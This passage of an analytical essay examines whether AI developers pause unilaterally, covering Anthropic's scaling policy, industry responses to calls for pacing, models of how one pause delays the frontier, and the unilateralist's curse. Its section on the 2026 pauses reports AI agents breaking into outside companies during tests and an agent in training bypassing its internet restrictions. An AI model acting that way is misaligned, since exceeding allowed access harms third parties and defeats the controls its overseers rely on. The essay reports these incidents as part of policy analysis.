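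Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. It will delay if it has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon build one can show that it has contained the catastrophic risk, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. A player in an assurance game behaves this way, holding back only when it is confident about the others. The policy makes no such promise for a close race in which some competitors are careless, where keeping a promise to delay would require the greatest sacrifice. If every company adopted the same rule, each could wait for evidence that the others had acted first.

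Anthropic's old pledge to pause may have been weaker than it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, notes that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A rival that read the policy closely would have known that the pause was conditional. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy to version 3.4, which still contains an appendix on competitors.

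### The pauses of 2026

That same month, developers began to stop parts of their work because their own systems had caused harm. AI agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then suspended for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic found that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

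OpenAI stopped more of its work in September. After an agent in training bypassed restrictions on its internet access, the company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Press Trust of India described the incident in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

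OpenAI's competitors kept going. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*. Both companies must have begun this work long before OpenAI's September pause, so the releases are evidence that they carried on, but not that they sped up to fill a gap.

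These pauses are also a poor test of restraint for the sake of others. A company whose agents break into other people's computers faces lawsuits, investigations and worried customers, so it has selfish reasons to stop. Each pause covered only part of a company's work, and outsiders can't tell how much it slowed the company's progress.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called more broadly for companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed to be paced and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario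 Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, though he said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

None of these replies committed a company to slow down unilaterally. OpenAI matched the least demanding part of the proposal. That part could still matter, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm has more reason to hold back if its rival would quickly learn that the firm had broken away. President Trump was less receptive, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The accord he signed with six technology companies on 29 September is voluntary and deals with internal controls and auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have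 signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

### How far does one pause delay the frontier?

To judge a lone pause, we would need to know how much it changes when the most advanced systems reach a dangerous level of capability. Nobody has measured this. The closest evidence is about how long leaders stay in front. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, found that the lead on its capabilities index, which combines results from many tests, changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader stayed in front for about seven weeks.

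A leader that stops can therefore expect somebody to overtake it soon, so it can't hold the frontier still for long on its own. But this doesn't mean that its pause would delay the frontier by seven weeks, or that it would make no difference.

Suppose two developers take turns releasing a model every seven weeks, and each release is 2 points better than the last one from either developer. Then one stops. If the other was progressing independently, it still releases a model every 14 weeks that is 4 points better than its previous one, so any given level of capability arrives at most seven weeks late. But if each developer was learning from the other's latest model, the remaining one may improve by only 2 points every 14 weeks. Progress then runs at half its old speed, and the delay keeps growing. The remaining developer might instead take over its rival's customers, staff and computer chips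 and release twice as often, which would prevent any delay. All three possibilities are consistent with the same history of lead changes.

Release dates could also mislead. A company may have an unreleased model that is better than the one it sells, and a change of lead may reflect a large advance or a difference of a fraction of a point. To learn how competitors responded to a pause, researchers would need to see what those companies had in development beforehand and whether they changed their training schedules, hiring or safety spending during it. OpenAI's September pause might provide such evidence if the companies opened their records to outside evaluators.

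Even a short delay can be valuable if developers use it to make their systems safer. In Tan's model of the race, a system becomes safer with more time. With the figures used earlier, seven extra weeks would cut the risk from 10 per cent to about 8.5 per cent. For a system worth 5 that costs 1 to build, letting a rival deploy seven weeks later is better than deploying first when the loss from a catastrophe exceeds about 235, or 47 times the system's value. Someone who fears extinction could easily put the loss above that. However, the rate at which safety improves is invented, and a rival that spends the seven weeks making its system more powerful would not reduce the risk at all.

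### The unilateralist's curse

Anthropic's argument depends on its being more careful than the companies that would carry on without it, and Anthropic says in its policy that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a reason to be wary of such judgements. In the paper, several well-meaning parties each estimate, with some error, whether a step would do more good than harm. Any of them can take the step alone, so whether it is taken depends on the most optimistic estimate.

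The problem gets worse as the group grows, even if nobody is reckless. If a step is harmful and each party has an independent 10 per cent chance of mistakenly approving it, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 19 per cent with two parties, 41 per cent with five and 65 per cent with ten.

The same thing can happen when developers judge their own safety. Suppose five companies each have a system that is 80 per cent likely to be safe. Each company's tests independently overstate this by 10 percentage points or understate it by 10, with equal probability, and each company deploys if its estimate is at least 90 per cent. The chance that at least one company deploys is then 97 per cent, and any company that deploys believes the risk is half its true level. If the five averaged their estimates first, the average would reach 90 per cent only if all five tests overstated safety, which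 has a 3 per cent chance.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that each party in this position share its evidence, allow for the chance that it is the optimistic one, or defer to the group's judgement. A developer that thinks it should win because its system is safer, the belief behind Tan's saviour premium, should therefore ask why its competitors think the same about theirs. It may still be right, since some company must be the most careful. But its confidence is weak evidence that its system is safer, and an outside evaluator who had seen several companies' systems would be a better judge.

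The curse has less force when rivals will deploy anyway, because the optimist's decision then no longer determines the outcome for everyone. It also accounts only for honest mistakes, whereas companies also differ in how much they could gain from racing. But each developer can only estimate whether its rivals will deploy anyway. If several developers are holding back and any of them can end the pause, the first to break it will tend to be the one that most overestimates how likely the others are to cheat.
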